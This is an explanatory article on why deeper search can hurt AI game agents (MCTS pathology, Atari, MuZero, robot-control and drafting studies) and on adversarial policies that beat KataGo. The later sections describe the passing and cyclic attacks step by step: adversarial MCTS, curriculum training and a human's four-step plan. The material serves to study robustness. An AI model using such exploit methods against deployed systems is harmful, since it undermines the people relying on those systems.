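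Deeper search can still lead to worse decisions in parts of real games. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) found this pathology in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. It was most pronounced when there were many moves per position, neighbouring positions had dissimilar values and the evaluation had few distinct scores. *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau) argues that every game that either player could win should have some positions where deeper search hurts.

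When neighbouring positions have similar true values, a single misjudgment is less likely to change the decision. This similarity protects chess programs from the classic pathology, but not from an error that runs through a whole branch of the tree. A neural network is likely to make similar errors on neighbouring positions because it gives similar outputs for positions it represents similarly, and averaging the evaluations then does less to reduce the error.

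### A version for Monte Carlo tree search

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, asked whether a search that averages can suffer from the same problem. They studied UCT, an older form of MCTS that has no policy network. It gives every untried move the same chance and follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × √(log N(s) / N(s, a))

In the artificial games, every position has a true value of +1 or -1. In a lost position, every move loses. In a won position, at least one move wins, and each of the others loses with a fixed probability called the critical rate. At a critical rate of 0, a player who is winning cannot make a mistake, while at 1, only one move keeps the win.

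They prove that at a critical rate of 1, a UCT search of N positions shows lookahead pathology if

c ≥ √(N³ / (2 log N))

even if the evaluation of every position is perfect. The condition is extreme. For 800 positions, c would have to be about 6,200, whereas AlphaZero's exploration constant is about 1.25. The formulas differ, so the two constants are not directly comparable, but a c of 6,200 makes the exploration bonus so large that the values hardly matter. UCT then spreads its visits evenly and builds the tree one level at a time.

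The proof works because averages over deep levels of the tree become uninformative. Suppose there are two moves per position. The following percentages come from applying Nguyen and Ramanujan's rules for these games:

| Levels below the move | Won positions after the right move | Won positions after the wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
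| 4 | 37.5% | 31.25% |

The difference halves at every level, and most positions in an evenly grown tree are near the bottom, so the averages for the right and wrong moves become almost equal. The perfect evaluation would have identified the right one without any search below either move. Averaging reduces random errors in the thirty-move example, but here it mixes useful information with positions that neither player would reach with good play. Minimax would select the right move with perfect evaluations because it ignores the bad moves.

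Nguyen and Ramanujan also ran simulations with more ordinary constants and imperfect evaluations. They generated 500 games for each combination of settings and compared searches of up to 100,000 steps with searches of 10 steps. They drew the evaluations from the distribution of scores that Stockfish gives to won and lost chess positions. At a critical rate of 1, longer searches eventually made worse decisions with every exploration constant and number of moves they tried. At 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves and the search explored evenly. At 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

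About 40% to 50% of the sampled chess positions had an estimated critical rate above 0.9, so unforgiving positions are common in real games. But the simulations draw each position's evaluation independently, given whether the position is won or lost. This leaves out the close resemblance between neighbouring positions, which helps in real chess. UCT also lacks AlphaZero's priors, which direct visits away from moves that look bad. The results show that averaging does not always prevent pathology, but not that AlphaZero suffers from it. Even UCT showed few signs of pathology in small versions of Pearl's game.

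### Shallow traps

A shallow trap is a position in which the opponent can force a win within a few moves. In earlier work, Ramanujan, Ashish Sabharwal and Bart Selman found that UCT tends to misjudge such positions. Suppose a move allows 30 replies, of which one wins for the opponent and the other 29 leave the program with a value of 0.6. The move's true value is -1, but an equal average over the replies is (29 × 0.6 - 1) / 30, or about 0.55.

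AlphaZero does not weight the replies equally. Once its search finds the opponent's winning reply, it chooses that reply repeatedly, and the move's average value falls. But that reply can be hard to find. Suppose the policy network gives the winning reply a prior of 0.1% and another reply the remaining 99.9%, and the values after the other reply average 0. Under AlphaZero's formula, the search first tries the winning reply after about 1,000 visits to the position. Even if it then chooses that reply 1,000 times in a row and gets -1 each time, the move's average falls only to -0.5.

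A trap leads to amplification if the policy network alone would have avoided it but the misleading average drew the search into it, making the program's choice worse. If the policy network would have played into the trap anyway, the search has only failed to correct the error.

### Finished games and training with search

The exact scores of finished games limit how much search can amplify the network's errors, because those errors can't affect the scores. For the classic form of pathology, *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* cites earlier theoretical analyses showing that a pathological game tree stops being pathological if the chance that any given position ends the game exceeds a certain threshold.

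In Go, this protection is weak until the late stages of a game, and MuZero lacks it altogether.

Training with search provides another check on the value network's errors. If AlphaZero's value network overrates a type of position, the search steers self-play games towards it, and those games tend to generate the data that corrects the error. Hallak and colleagues' Atari agents lacked this check because they learned their values before search was added. Hallak and colleagues note that agents trained with search avoid the distribution shift they analysed.

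But search during training can also hide errors. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues illustrate this with a fish that has to find a bucket of gold on a grid while avoiding sharks. Without search, the fish swims into a shark, receives a penalty and learns to avoid the route. If it searches two steps ahead, it sees the shark just in time and turns aside. It may then keep returning to the dangerous area, because its value function learns about the penalty only much later. On a 10×10 grid with an exact simulator, searching one or two steps ahead worked better than no search early in training but worse later. Searching ten steps ahead worked best.

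AlphaZero can learn to avoid a danger that only its search detected, because its policy network learns to copy the search. But it trains only on positions that occur in its games, not on every position its search evaluates. If the search always avoids a certain kind of position, the value network gets little training on it. Accurate judgments of such positions may matter later, in a much longer search or against an opponent with an unusual style.

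## Has search made trained agents worse?

In some experiments on Atari games and simulated robot tasks, search lowered the scores of trained agents, sometimes even when it used an exact simulator. In other experiments, including one on small-board Go, search made the agent much stronger. Much of the difference depends on whether the value network had learned from the kinds of positions that the search reaches.

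### Search added to finished Atari agents

Hallak and colleagues started from publicly available agents that had learned Atari games from 50 million frames using the Rainbow method. These agents reach superhuman scores without searching, by taking the action with the highest estimated future reward. The researchers added the search described in the previous section, with its exact simulator, looking up to four actions ahead, and compared median scores over 200 games.

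Search lowered the scores in many of the games, sometimes to the level of random play, even though it let the agent see the real consequences of each action. The drop was particularly severe when the search looked only one step ahead. In Breakout, which has four actions, the agent and its own one-step search chose the same action in 18% of states, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. In Frostbite, which has 18 actions and where scores fell most, they agreed in 1.96% of states, compared with about 6% for random choice. Random noise in the estimates would not push agreement below the level of random choice, so the search was biased against the agent's usual action.

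In one Breakout frame, for example, the ball is falling and the paddle should move left. The agent's estimates for that frame also favour moving left. The network correctly gives the state after that move a low value, because the agent is about to lose. But it overestimates the states that follow the other actions, which the agent rarely visited late in training, so the search moves the paddle right.

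The correction described in the previous section, which subtracts the expected bias from unusual actions, reversed the result. Scores rose steadily with search depth in every game tested. At depth four they were often more than double the original agent's, and in BeamRider they were about five times as high. Uncorrected search did as well only in Asteroids. Hallak and colleagues tried several values for a constant that scales the correction, so tuning may explain part of the gain. Still, both searches used the same simulator and network, and differed only in how they compared familiar actions with unfamiliar ones.

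Hallak and colleagues also used DQN, a simpler method than Rainbow, to train new agents that searched from the start and so avoided this mismatch. After two days of training on the same hardware, the score in Space Invaders was 675 with one-step search and 2,550 with four-step search. In Asteroids, it rose from 2,093 to 17,929. Scores in Breakout and Video Pinball improved less evenly.

### MuZero with more and less search

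Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much MuZero depends on search. They used eight tasks, including two Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, three control tasks with simulated bodies, and 9×9 Go.

MuZero searches both during training and during play. Agents that searched only during training kept a median of 90.3% of the full program's score, so in most tasks search mattered more for learning than for choosing moves during play. Go and Acrobot were among the exceptions. In Go, MuZero won 72% of its games against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, when it searched during play, and 40% when it didn't. In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up and balance a double pendulum, it scored 620 with search and 203 without.

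On most tasks, limiting the search tree to two moves during training produced about as strong a policy network as deeper trees did. Deeper trees helped in Go and Sokoban, but two moves still gave reasonable results there.

Too much search could harm agents in both training and play. More visits during training generally improved the policy network, but beyond a certain number they weakened it in many of the tasks. In a separate test, finished agents that had trained with 10 to 50 visits per move played with 625. Their median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with their usual search. Scores fell in Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pacman, but rose slightly in Acrobot and Sokoban. The test left out Go, where Schrittwieser and colleagues had already found that longer searches helped.

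Errors in MuZero's learned model could explain the decline, so Hamrick and colleagues repeated the test with the real simulator. More search then tended to help in every task except the Atari game Hero, though the typical gain was only about two percentage points. In Minipacman mazes that the agents had not trained on, scores still began to fall at 3,125 visits with the simulator, compared with 125 with the learned model. Since the simulator makes no mistakes, the decline with the simulator must come from the policy and value networks.

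Switching to breadth-first search caused the largest failure. This search tries every action at one depth before going deeper, and here it ignored the policy network. Performance collapsed with any amount of it, even with an exact simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so five steps of this search evaluate each action once. Choosing the action with the highest resulting value was already much worse than following the policy network without search. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that the value network makes larger errors after actions that the policy network considers unlikely. However, their breadth-first search also took the maximum of the values instead of averaging them, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the policy network.

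### When search collects the training data

*Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates* (Hamrick, Bapst and colleagues, 2019) found that training with search doesn't guarantee a good value network, in tasks where an agent stacks virtual blocks to cover obstacles. During training, the agent used ten steps of tree search per action with an exact simulator, and its value network learned only from the actions the search selected.

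Like the fish in the previous section, the agent rarely learned how bad the avoided actions were. Without search, the finished agent performed very poorly. In two of the three tasks, it also got worse when the search was much longer than in training, because a longer search relied on the same inaccurate values in more places. Also training the network on the values the search had calculated, including those of rejected actions, solved the problem. The agent could then learn that an action was bad without taking it.

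*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) describes a related mismatch. It compares two agents that control simulated robots: TD-MPC2, which normally searches, and MR.Q, which normally does not. Both learn their models and value networks in similar ways. The search samples sequences of three actions, adds up the rewards that the learned model predicts for them, and uses the value network to estimate the rewards that follow. It keeps the best sequences and samples new ones near them.

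Adding this search to MR.Q lowered its score in 16 of 17 tasks, while adding it to TD-MPC2 raised its score in 12. In the task of making a humanoid figure stand, which is scored up to 1,000, search lowered MR.Q's score by 757 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 234. Yet MR.Q predicted future reward more accurately in this task, with an average error of about 4, compared with about 41 for TD-MPC2. Across the tasks, the two models predicted the robot's movements about equally well, so accuracy alone did not determine whether search helped.

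Chang and colleagues trace the problem to the target that the value network learns from:

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ Q(s', π(s'))

Here a is the action taken in state s, r is the reward, s' is the next state and γ is the discount. The search chose a, but the target uses the policy network π to choose the next action. If the search never takes that action in s', the data do not include its outcome. The network can then keep overestimating its value, and the target passes the overestimate back to earlier states.

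Measurements fit this explanation. With search added, MR.Q overestimated its future rewards in nearly every task. Search helped only in Ant, a four-legged robot task, where the overestimation was smallest. TD-MPC2 overestimated less overall, but its estimates were also high in the five tasks where search lowered its score.

The researchers corrected this by making the estimates pessimistic. They trained ten value networks and used the lowest estimate, both in the training target and at the end of each sequence in the search. Estimates from separately trained networks tend to vary more for unfamiliar actions than for familiar ones. Suppose three networks rate a familiar action at 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62, and an unfamiliar one at 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90. The unfamiliar action has the higher average (0.65 against 0.60) but the lower minimum (0.45 against 0.58), so using the minimum favours the familiar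 action.

| Benchmark (each has its own scale) | MR.Q without search | MR.Q with search | With search and ten value networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench, no hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench, with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The version in the last column also includes a few smaller changes, but the number of networks mattered a great deal. Using two networks instead of ten lowered the score by 0.63 on Gym and by 0.40 on HumanoidBench with hands. It lowered the Control Suite score by only 0.04, and on that benchmark the original agent without search remained slightly ahead.

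Search can also fail when every estimate is right. Chang and colleagues describe a chain of states in which one of ten actions leads to the next state and the other nine lead to a dead end. A search that samples 1,000 random sequences has a 63% chance of finding a correct sequence of three actions, but about a one in ten million chance of finding a correct sequence of ten. An agent that followed a perfect value network would take the right action every time. AlphaZero is less exposed to both problems because its policy network directs the search and its value network learns from games played using that search.

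### Searching beyond 1.94 million human drafts

A value network can also be trained entirely on other people's decisions. In *Searching Beyond the Data*, Segan, Pysher and colleagues (2026) trained one on 1.94 million drafts from the team game *Heroes of the Storm*. In a draft, which takes place before the match, the two teams take turns banning six characters and picking ten from a pool of 90. The network predicts the winner from the draft alone and is right about 57% of the time, because the result depends mostly on how people play the match.

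They then built a drafting program with an AlphaZero-style search. Each visit ends with a complete draft, which the value network scores. The search does not include the match itself, so it never reaches an exact result.

Segan and colleagues counted a team as rare if it included three heroes who had appeared together fewer than 25 times in the training data. By this measure, 63% of the program's teams were rare, compared with 5% of human teams. Most were only slightly unfamiliar, and just one of 17,200 teams contained a trio that people had never played. The program also reused a few trios often. One trio, which appeared 13 times in the training data, accounted for about a third of the program's rare teams.

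If the value network were less reliable for rare teams, the search would be favouring teams that the network misjudges. The researchers checked this on 260,539 later matches. After allowing for the strength of the individual heroes, the map and the players' skill level, they measured how much of the extra value that the network attributed to a combination of heroes appeared in the results. The share was 92% for rare teams and 87% for common ones, a difference within the margin of error.

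The 10% of human teams to which the network assigned the most combination value won about 1.4 percentage points less often than predicted. The gap was about the same for rare and common teams, although the figure for rare teams is much less certain. Segan and colleagues call this overestimate a winner's curse, another name for the optimizer's curse, which can occur even in familiar positions.

Nobody knows a team's true win probability, so the researchers used simulated worlds to measure how much these errors hurt the search. Each world is a statistical model fitted to the real matches, in which every possible team has a known true strength. Replacing the learned values with the true ones raised the win probability achieved by the search by 1.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 3.6).

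This figure compares the search with a perfectly informed search, so it does not mean that searching made the program worse. Without search, the program's policy network was 2.4 points below the perfectly informed search. Searching with the learned values still gained about 0.8 points, although the value network's errors limited the gain.

A flawed version of the value network misled the search. Some of the network's inputs are win rates from past matches, and in this version those win rates included the result of the match the network was learning to predict, so it became overconfident. Searching with it raised the program's own predicted win rate, while independent models rated its drafts lower.

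### The price of staying with familiar teams

One remedy is to restrict the search to combinations that are common in the data. Segan and colleagues tried a rule against picking any hero who would complete a rare trio, unless no other legal pick remained. The rule cut the share of rare teams from 63% to 0.8%, but it lowered win probability in the simulated worlds by 2.6 points, more than the 1.6 points lost to the value network's errors. Even a search that used the true values lost 3.0 points under the rule, because many good teams are rare. Raising the threshold for rarity from 25 appearances to 200 increased the loss to 6.0 points.

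The rule would do more good than harm only if rare teams were about 4.5 points worse than the network predicted. In the real matches, the difference appears to be at most about 2 points. But that limit comes from rare teams that people chose, and the network's errors may differ for teams that the search chooses. In the simulated worlds, the fitted model's 90% intervals contained the true value for about 90% of the teams that people chose, but for only 63% to 89% of those that the search chose.

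The restriction hurt performance less when the program also trained under it, with the loss falling from 2.6 points to 1.1. A policy network trained without the rule favors teams that the rule forbids and has had little training on the alternatives. With further search during the draft, 99.7% of the program's teams stayed within the limit, and the researchers detected no loss compared with the unrestricted policy.

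They also tested pessimistic values, using the average of 20 models minus one or two standard deviations. This left the share of rare teams almost unchanged and did not make the drafts stronger. The result probably differs from Chang and colleagues' because the errors were of a different kind. In the robot tasks, overestimates came from actions missing from the data, where separately trained networks tend to give different estimates. In the drafts, the network overrated the teams it preferred equally whether they were rare or common, so disagreement between models was a poor indicator of the error.

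### Board games with known answers

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp, two games small enough for exact solvers to play perfectly, and compared the programs' moves with the solvers' moves. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a rectangular board together with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the poisoned top-left corner loses.

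In 60 self-play games of Connect Four, 78.5% of the program's moves matched the solver's, but every game contained a mistake, typically within the first few moves. The solver ranks faster wins higher, so some of these mistakes may only have delayed a win. In Chomp on a 10×11 board, which is a cleaner test, 47.4% of the moves were right and the first move was wrong in all 60 games. Play became consistently correct only near the end, when few squares remained and the search could more easily reach finished games.

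Kong and colleagues then added the solver's moves to the policy network's training and left the search procedure unchanged. The program played all 60 games on the 10×11 board perfectly. The same search could therefore produce perfect play on that board when it had a better policy network than self-play alone had produced. The experiment kept the amount of search fixed, so it does not show whether more search would have helped or hurt the original program.

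*Search-contempt* (2025) describes a chess self-play game in which a search with only five positions in its tree played into a position the network had misjudged. The network rated the position at 0.004, almost exactly even, when its true value was about -0.82. One move later, the network's estimate had dropped to -0.34. The game used a modified tree search, designed to find positions that the network misjudges so that training can correct them, and the ordinary search would have played differently. The example shows that such errors exist within a move or two of normal play, but not how often ordinary search leads into them.

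Search helped even weak players in early work on backgammon. In 1997, Gerald Tesauro and Gregory Galperin reported in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* that simulating many games after each candidate move cut a simple network's average error by a factor of four or more. The program played each simulation until somebody won, so it compared moves by actual results instead of a network's estimates.

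None of these three studies tests whether a board-game program plays worse as its search grows. Nguyen and Ramanujan did test that, but in artificial games.

### Familiar positions and exact outcomes

The studies differ in how well the value network's training matched the search, and in how much the search could find out without it.

| Experiment | Training matched the search? | Exact information in the search | Effect of search |
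|---|---|---|---|
| Hallak and colleagues, finished Atari agents | No | Rewards for up to four steps | Often worse |
| Hallak and colleagues, agents trained with search | Yes | Rewards for up to four steps | Generally better with depth |
| Hamrick and colleagues, MuZero on 9×9 Go | Yes | None, learned model | Much better |
| Hamrick and colleagues, breadth-first search | No | Exact simulator | Much worse |
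| Chang and colleagues, MR.Q | Partly: search chose the actions, but the targets assumed another policy | None, learned model | Worse in 16 of 17 tasks |
| Segan and colleagues, drafting | Partly: human drafts, mostly close to the search's choices | None, the match comes later | Slightly better |

Search made the Atari agents worse even with an exact simulator, because it provided real rewards for only a few steps of a long game and the value network still supplied most of each estimate. In the backgammon simulations, by contrast, exact results replaced the estimates. In cases between these two, the match between training and search seems to matter more than the simulator's accuracy, since MuZero gained a great deal from search in Go with a model it had learned. The comparison is loose, because the studies also used different tasks and kinds of search.

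Search is less likely to make AlphaZero and KataGo worse, because they train with the same kind of search that they use in play and can reach exact results towards the end of a game. But training matches play only in the positions that self-play produces, and a real opponent, who chooses half the moves, can lead the game to other positions.

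## How were superhuman Go programs beaten?

Wang and colleagues trained programs, called adversaries, to beat a fixed KataGo program, called the victim. Each adversary learned an adversarial policy, a way of playing that aims to beat one particular opponent by provoking its mistakes. One adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, and another won by capturing a large loop of KataGo's stones.

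### What the attacker could do

Like any player, the adversary could only place stones or pass during a game. Its one advantage was that it could run KataGo's neural network on any position and read the output, though it couldn't see the network's parameters. Wang and colleagues call this gray-box access. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access to it, and KataGo is free to download.

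KataGo's network stayed frozen throughout, so it could not learn from its losses. People usually play against a fully trained, frozen network too.

A win over KataGo would not by itself reveal a weakness, because a stronger Go program would also win. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured how much computation the adversary needed and checked whether it lost to players KataGo would beat. In most experiments, the adversary played against the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating in 2022, which had taken at least 15,881 GPU-days to train.

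### Training against a frozen victim

Wang and colleagues trained the adversary by having it play against KataGo instead of itself, a method they call victim-play. The adversary learned only from positions where it was its turn to move. The rest of the training followed KataGo's own method, including extra training targets such as ownership. Those targets helped at the start, when the adversary had random parameters and lost almost every game, because even a lost game shows who ended up owning each point. The adversary's network was much smaller than KataGo's, with 6 blocks of layers compared with 40.

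The tree search also had to change, because an ordinary search picks the opponent's replies much as it picks the program's own moves. Suppose a trap wins the game (+1) if KataGo passes and loses it (-1) if KataGo defends. An ordinary search soon concentrates on the defence and values the trap at close to -1. But if KataGo's policy network gives the pass a probability of 0.9, the trap is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (-1) = 0.8 against KataGo without search.

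Wang and colleagues' version of Monte Carlo tree search, called adversarial MCTS, estimates how well the adversary will do against KataGo. On the adversary's turns in the tree, it follows the move with the highest PUCT score, as AlphaZero does. On KataGo's turns, it samples a move from the probabilities given by KataGo's policy network. When it averages the values of positions in the tree, it leaves out those where KataGo is to move, unless the game has ended there.

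This is a good model of KataGo without search, but it underestimates KataGo with search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's own search for every simulated reply. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for KataGo, that could take about 2.5 million visits per move, so Wang and colleagues used the first version for training.

An untrained adversary that played only the strongest KataGo would have almost no wins to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore used a curriculum, a series of opponents of increasing strength. The weaker opponents were networks that KataGo's developer had published from every stage of its training. The passing adversary began against a network from about a quarter of the way through training and moved to a later one whenever it won more than half its games. The cyclic adversary began against a much earlier network. It worked through eleven networks without search,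 then faced the strongest one with 2 visits per move, then 4, then 8, and so on up to 131,072. Once the opponent used search, the adversary had to win 75% of its games before the number of visits increased.

### The passing attack

*Pass attack*, a page from FAR AI, where several members of the team work, describes the first adversary's strategy. The adversary secures a corner and leaves the rest of the board to KataGo, except for some weak stones it scatters there. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones, but it passes before it has finished securing its area. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game.

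The adversary then wins under the scoring rules. Suppose it plays Black and holds 100 points in the corner, plus 20 scattered stones. KataGo has 60 stones, and the remaining 181 points are empty and connect to both colours, so they count for neither player. Black wins by 120 points to 66.5, including 6.5 points of komi for KataGo. If KataGo had played on and captured the scattered stones, it could have won by 267.5 to 100.

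This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took 20.4 GPU-days, 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

Wang and colleagues examined another 250 games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them and won the other three (1.2%). After its last move in each game, its value network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, the network predicted a win by 134.5 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by 86.3.

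A neural network can learn to judge these positions well. Just before the games ended, the adversary's network predicted the final margin with a typical error of about 2 points, compared with about 223 for KataGo's. Wang and colleagues suggest that KataGo's network failed because the games looked very different from its self-play games, a case of distribution shift.

To check that passing caused the losses, the researchers added a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. The adversary then lost every game. The patch barely affected KataGo's ordinary strength, since the patched version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original with 2,048 visits each, but it created a new weakness. In some standoffs, called seki, whichever player moves first loses stones, so both should leave the area alone. When the patched KataGo had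 no other moves left, the rule forced it to play in the seki and lose its stones. Another adversary learned to set up such standoffs repeatedly.

### Was it only a quirk of scoring?

Many Go players objected that KataGo had really won these games. In the online discussion *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais*, one player argued that KataGo had correctly recognised the scattered stones as dead. Human players would have removed those stones before counting, giving KataGo a comfortable win. On this view, the adversary won only because an automatic scoring program could not tell dead stones from living ones.

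The objection fails because KataGo was playing for the same score that decided the games. Wang and colleagues set the network's rules input to the rules they used for scoring, and switched off the options that make KataGo pass early for the convenience of human opponents. KataGo had trained under these rules at least as often as under any other rule set. Its developer estimated their share of training at a few per cent, or 10% to 20% including rule sets that differ only in irrelevant details.

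The exception for areas enclosed by pass-alive groups did not apply in the published games, because KataGo's surrounding stones were not pass-alive. Part of the confusion arose because some critics thought KataGo had learned to rely on this exception. The player who had raised the objection withdrew it after checking the definition.

KataGo's behaviour with search supports the same conclusion. If it looks ahead to its own pass and the adversary's pass in reply, it reaches a finished game and gets the exact score, which is a loss, so it normally avoids passing. A program playing for the human score would have no reason to change its move.

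People still disagreed about how much the fault mattered. One participant accepted that the network's initial judgment was wrong but did not see this as a problem, because the network is meant to guide a search. KataGo's developer, quoted in the same discussion, reproduced the fault in the policy network but found that even a tiny amount of search removed it in the published positions. The passing attack is therefore good evidence of an error in KataGo's learned judgment, but only weak evidence about KataGo in normal use.

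### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the patched KataGo, which no longer lost to early passes. The new adversary won by capturing stones, so the objection about scoring does not apply to it.

At around 220 million training steps, the adversary was winning by leaving many of its own stones open to immediate capture around a large KataGo group, which then ran out of liberties. This worked only against KataGo without search. By about 270 million steps, the adversary had mostly switched to its final method, which used loops. Wang and colleagues did not know that Go programs had trouble with loops until the adversary began exploiting this weakness.

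A cyclic group is a connected group of stones that forms a closed loop around other stones. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* summarises the attack in two steps. The adversary first places a group of stones that KataGo surrounds, then surrounds KataGo's encircling stones.

A Go expert on the team analysed one such game, in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened with poor moves, and KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances rose above 90% before move 10. A strong human in KataGo's place would also have had a large advantage.

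At move 20 the adversary began a small square group in one quarter of the board. The group was dead by normal standards. Elsewhere the adversary mostly played near the edges and left the centre to KataGo. Wang and colleagues suspect this helped later, because KataGo could ignore single stones in an area where it was already strong.

At move 74 the adversary started using its "dead" stones to set up an encirclement. Over more than a hundred moves, it surrounded KataGo's stones in the top left, which had joined into a loop.

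Move 189 was KataGo's last chance to save the loop. A simple defensive move would have done so and kept KataGo's huge lead. In the expert's judgment, even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found it. KataGo played elsewhere and could no longer save the loop. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo had no way to recover.

In these games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture, too late to prevent it.

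The adversary depends almost entirely on that capture to win. FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* lists ten sample games against patched KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them, by between 47.5 and 133.5 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. Wang and colleagues examined ten adversary losses in a separate sample and found a loop, or a loop with one stone missing, in every game. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the loop but played badly, in some cases because its search did not account for KataGo looking ahead and defending.

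### How often it won, and what it cost

The cyclic adversary won all 1,048 games against patched KataGo without search. When patched KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, far more than it needs for superhuman play, the adversary still won 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7%). To check that the adversary was not exploiting the patch, Wang and colleagues also tested it against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, and it won 97.3% of 1,000 games.

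Training the adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Most of that computation went to KataGo's long searches late in the curriculum. The adversary played about 1 million training games, less than 2% of the 57 million that KataGo had played. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much computation as KataGo, already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

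This is much less computing than it took to train KataGo, but it is still a lot for an attack on one program. Wang and colleagues also tried playing random moves, filling the edges, spiralling inwards and copying KataGo's moves in mirror image, but none of these simple strategies worked well against the patched version. As far as they know, nobody had exploited the weakness during three years in which many Go players used KataGo.

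The cyclic attack has continued to work despite attempts to train networks against it. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a new cyclic adversary that won 56% of its games against a later KataGo network at 65,536 visits, even though that network had been trained on cyclic positions.

### A circle of wins

A Go novice on the team beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. The passing adversary lost to the same player by an overwhelming margin. Wang and colleagues also put the cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server, where it played over 2,300 games against the public. The server ranked it at about 17 kyu, the level of a novice.

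The results therefore form a circle. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo.

The adversary beats KataGo in 97.3% of games but loses to people who have barely learned Go, so no single scale of playing strength can represent these results. On the Elo scale, a 97.3% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 620 points. Adding that to KataGo's estimated rating of 4,500 at 512 visits would put the adversary above 5,100, well over a thousand points ahead of the best human.

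The adversary trained by Wang and colleagues beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and human amateurs beat the adversary. This circle rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that Wang and colleagues had found a way to train a strong Go player with less compute. It also shows how little KataGo's results against good players reveal about its results against every possible opponent. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier argument that such circles should become rarer as players of games like Go get stronger, but this one includes KataGo, which is among the strongest Go players ever.

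The adversary was at a slight disadvantage in its games against humans because its search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves, and that network is a poor model of how people play. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have helped much, since their adversaries often did badly even against other versions of KataGo. Late in training, for instance, the passing adversary won only about 22% of its games against the network it had first trained against.

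### Other programs and a human player

To test whether the weakness was an accident of one network's training, Wang and colleagues played the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs that learned by self-play. It beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games (6.1%) and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142 (3.5%). Leela Zero used up to 40,000 search visits per move and ELF OpenGo 80,000.

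These rates are low, but a player of novice strength would normally never beat such programs, and even the best humans almost never do. The adversary also predicted its opponents' replies using a network other than their own. The wins suggest that the other programs share the weakness, but they don't show how easy it is to exploit in those programs.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the attack from the adversary's games and carried it out without a computer. The Financial Times described Pelrine as one level below the top amateur ranking. On KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, the strongest KataGo program available on the server at the time, which the team had not set up. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

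Pelrine followed roughly the same plan each time:

1. Place a group of stones and get the program to surround it, so that the surrounding stones form a loop.
2. Surround the loop.
3. Make the capture certain before the program starts to defend.
4. Meanwhile, secure enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it a head start of three, five and then nine extra stones. According to Wang and colleagues, a professional given nine stones would win practically every game against any opponent, human or machine. By move 141 of the nine-stone game, Pelrine had surrounded one of the program's groups, but the encirclement had many gaps. The program could easily have made its group safe or captured some of the stones around it, but it did neither and resigned after losing the group.

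A person cannot memorise the quirks of a neural network, so Pelrine's success shows that the weakness covers a broad type of position rather than one special sequence of moves. It also shows that an attacker who has studied one program can beat another without access to its network. Pelrine was a strong player, though, who could already manage the rest of the board. Other people have since used the attack against the Go programs KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

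### An attack on AlphaZero

Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) had used a similar method against a copy of AlphaZero in *Approximate Exploitability*. They wanted to estimate exploitability, which is how much better the best possible opponent would do against a fixed player than against perfect play. Nobody can compute this exactly for Go, but any trained adversary gives a lower bound, because the best possible opponent would do at least as well.

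If a win scores 1 and a loss scores -1, and each side plays each colour equally often, perfect players average 0. An adversary that wins 65% of its games averages 0.65 - 0.35 = 0.30, so the victim's exploitability is at least 0.30, out of a maximum of 1. A win rate of 97.3% gives a lower bound of about 0.95.

Wang and colleagues report that the adversary won 90% of its games against AlphaZero without search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits. Like their own adversary, it used the victim's policy network in its search and trained against a victim that searched more and more, but its curriculum did not include earlier versions of the victim.

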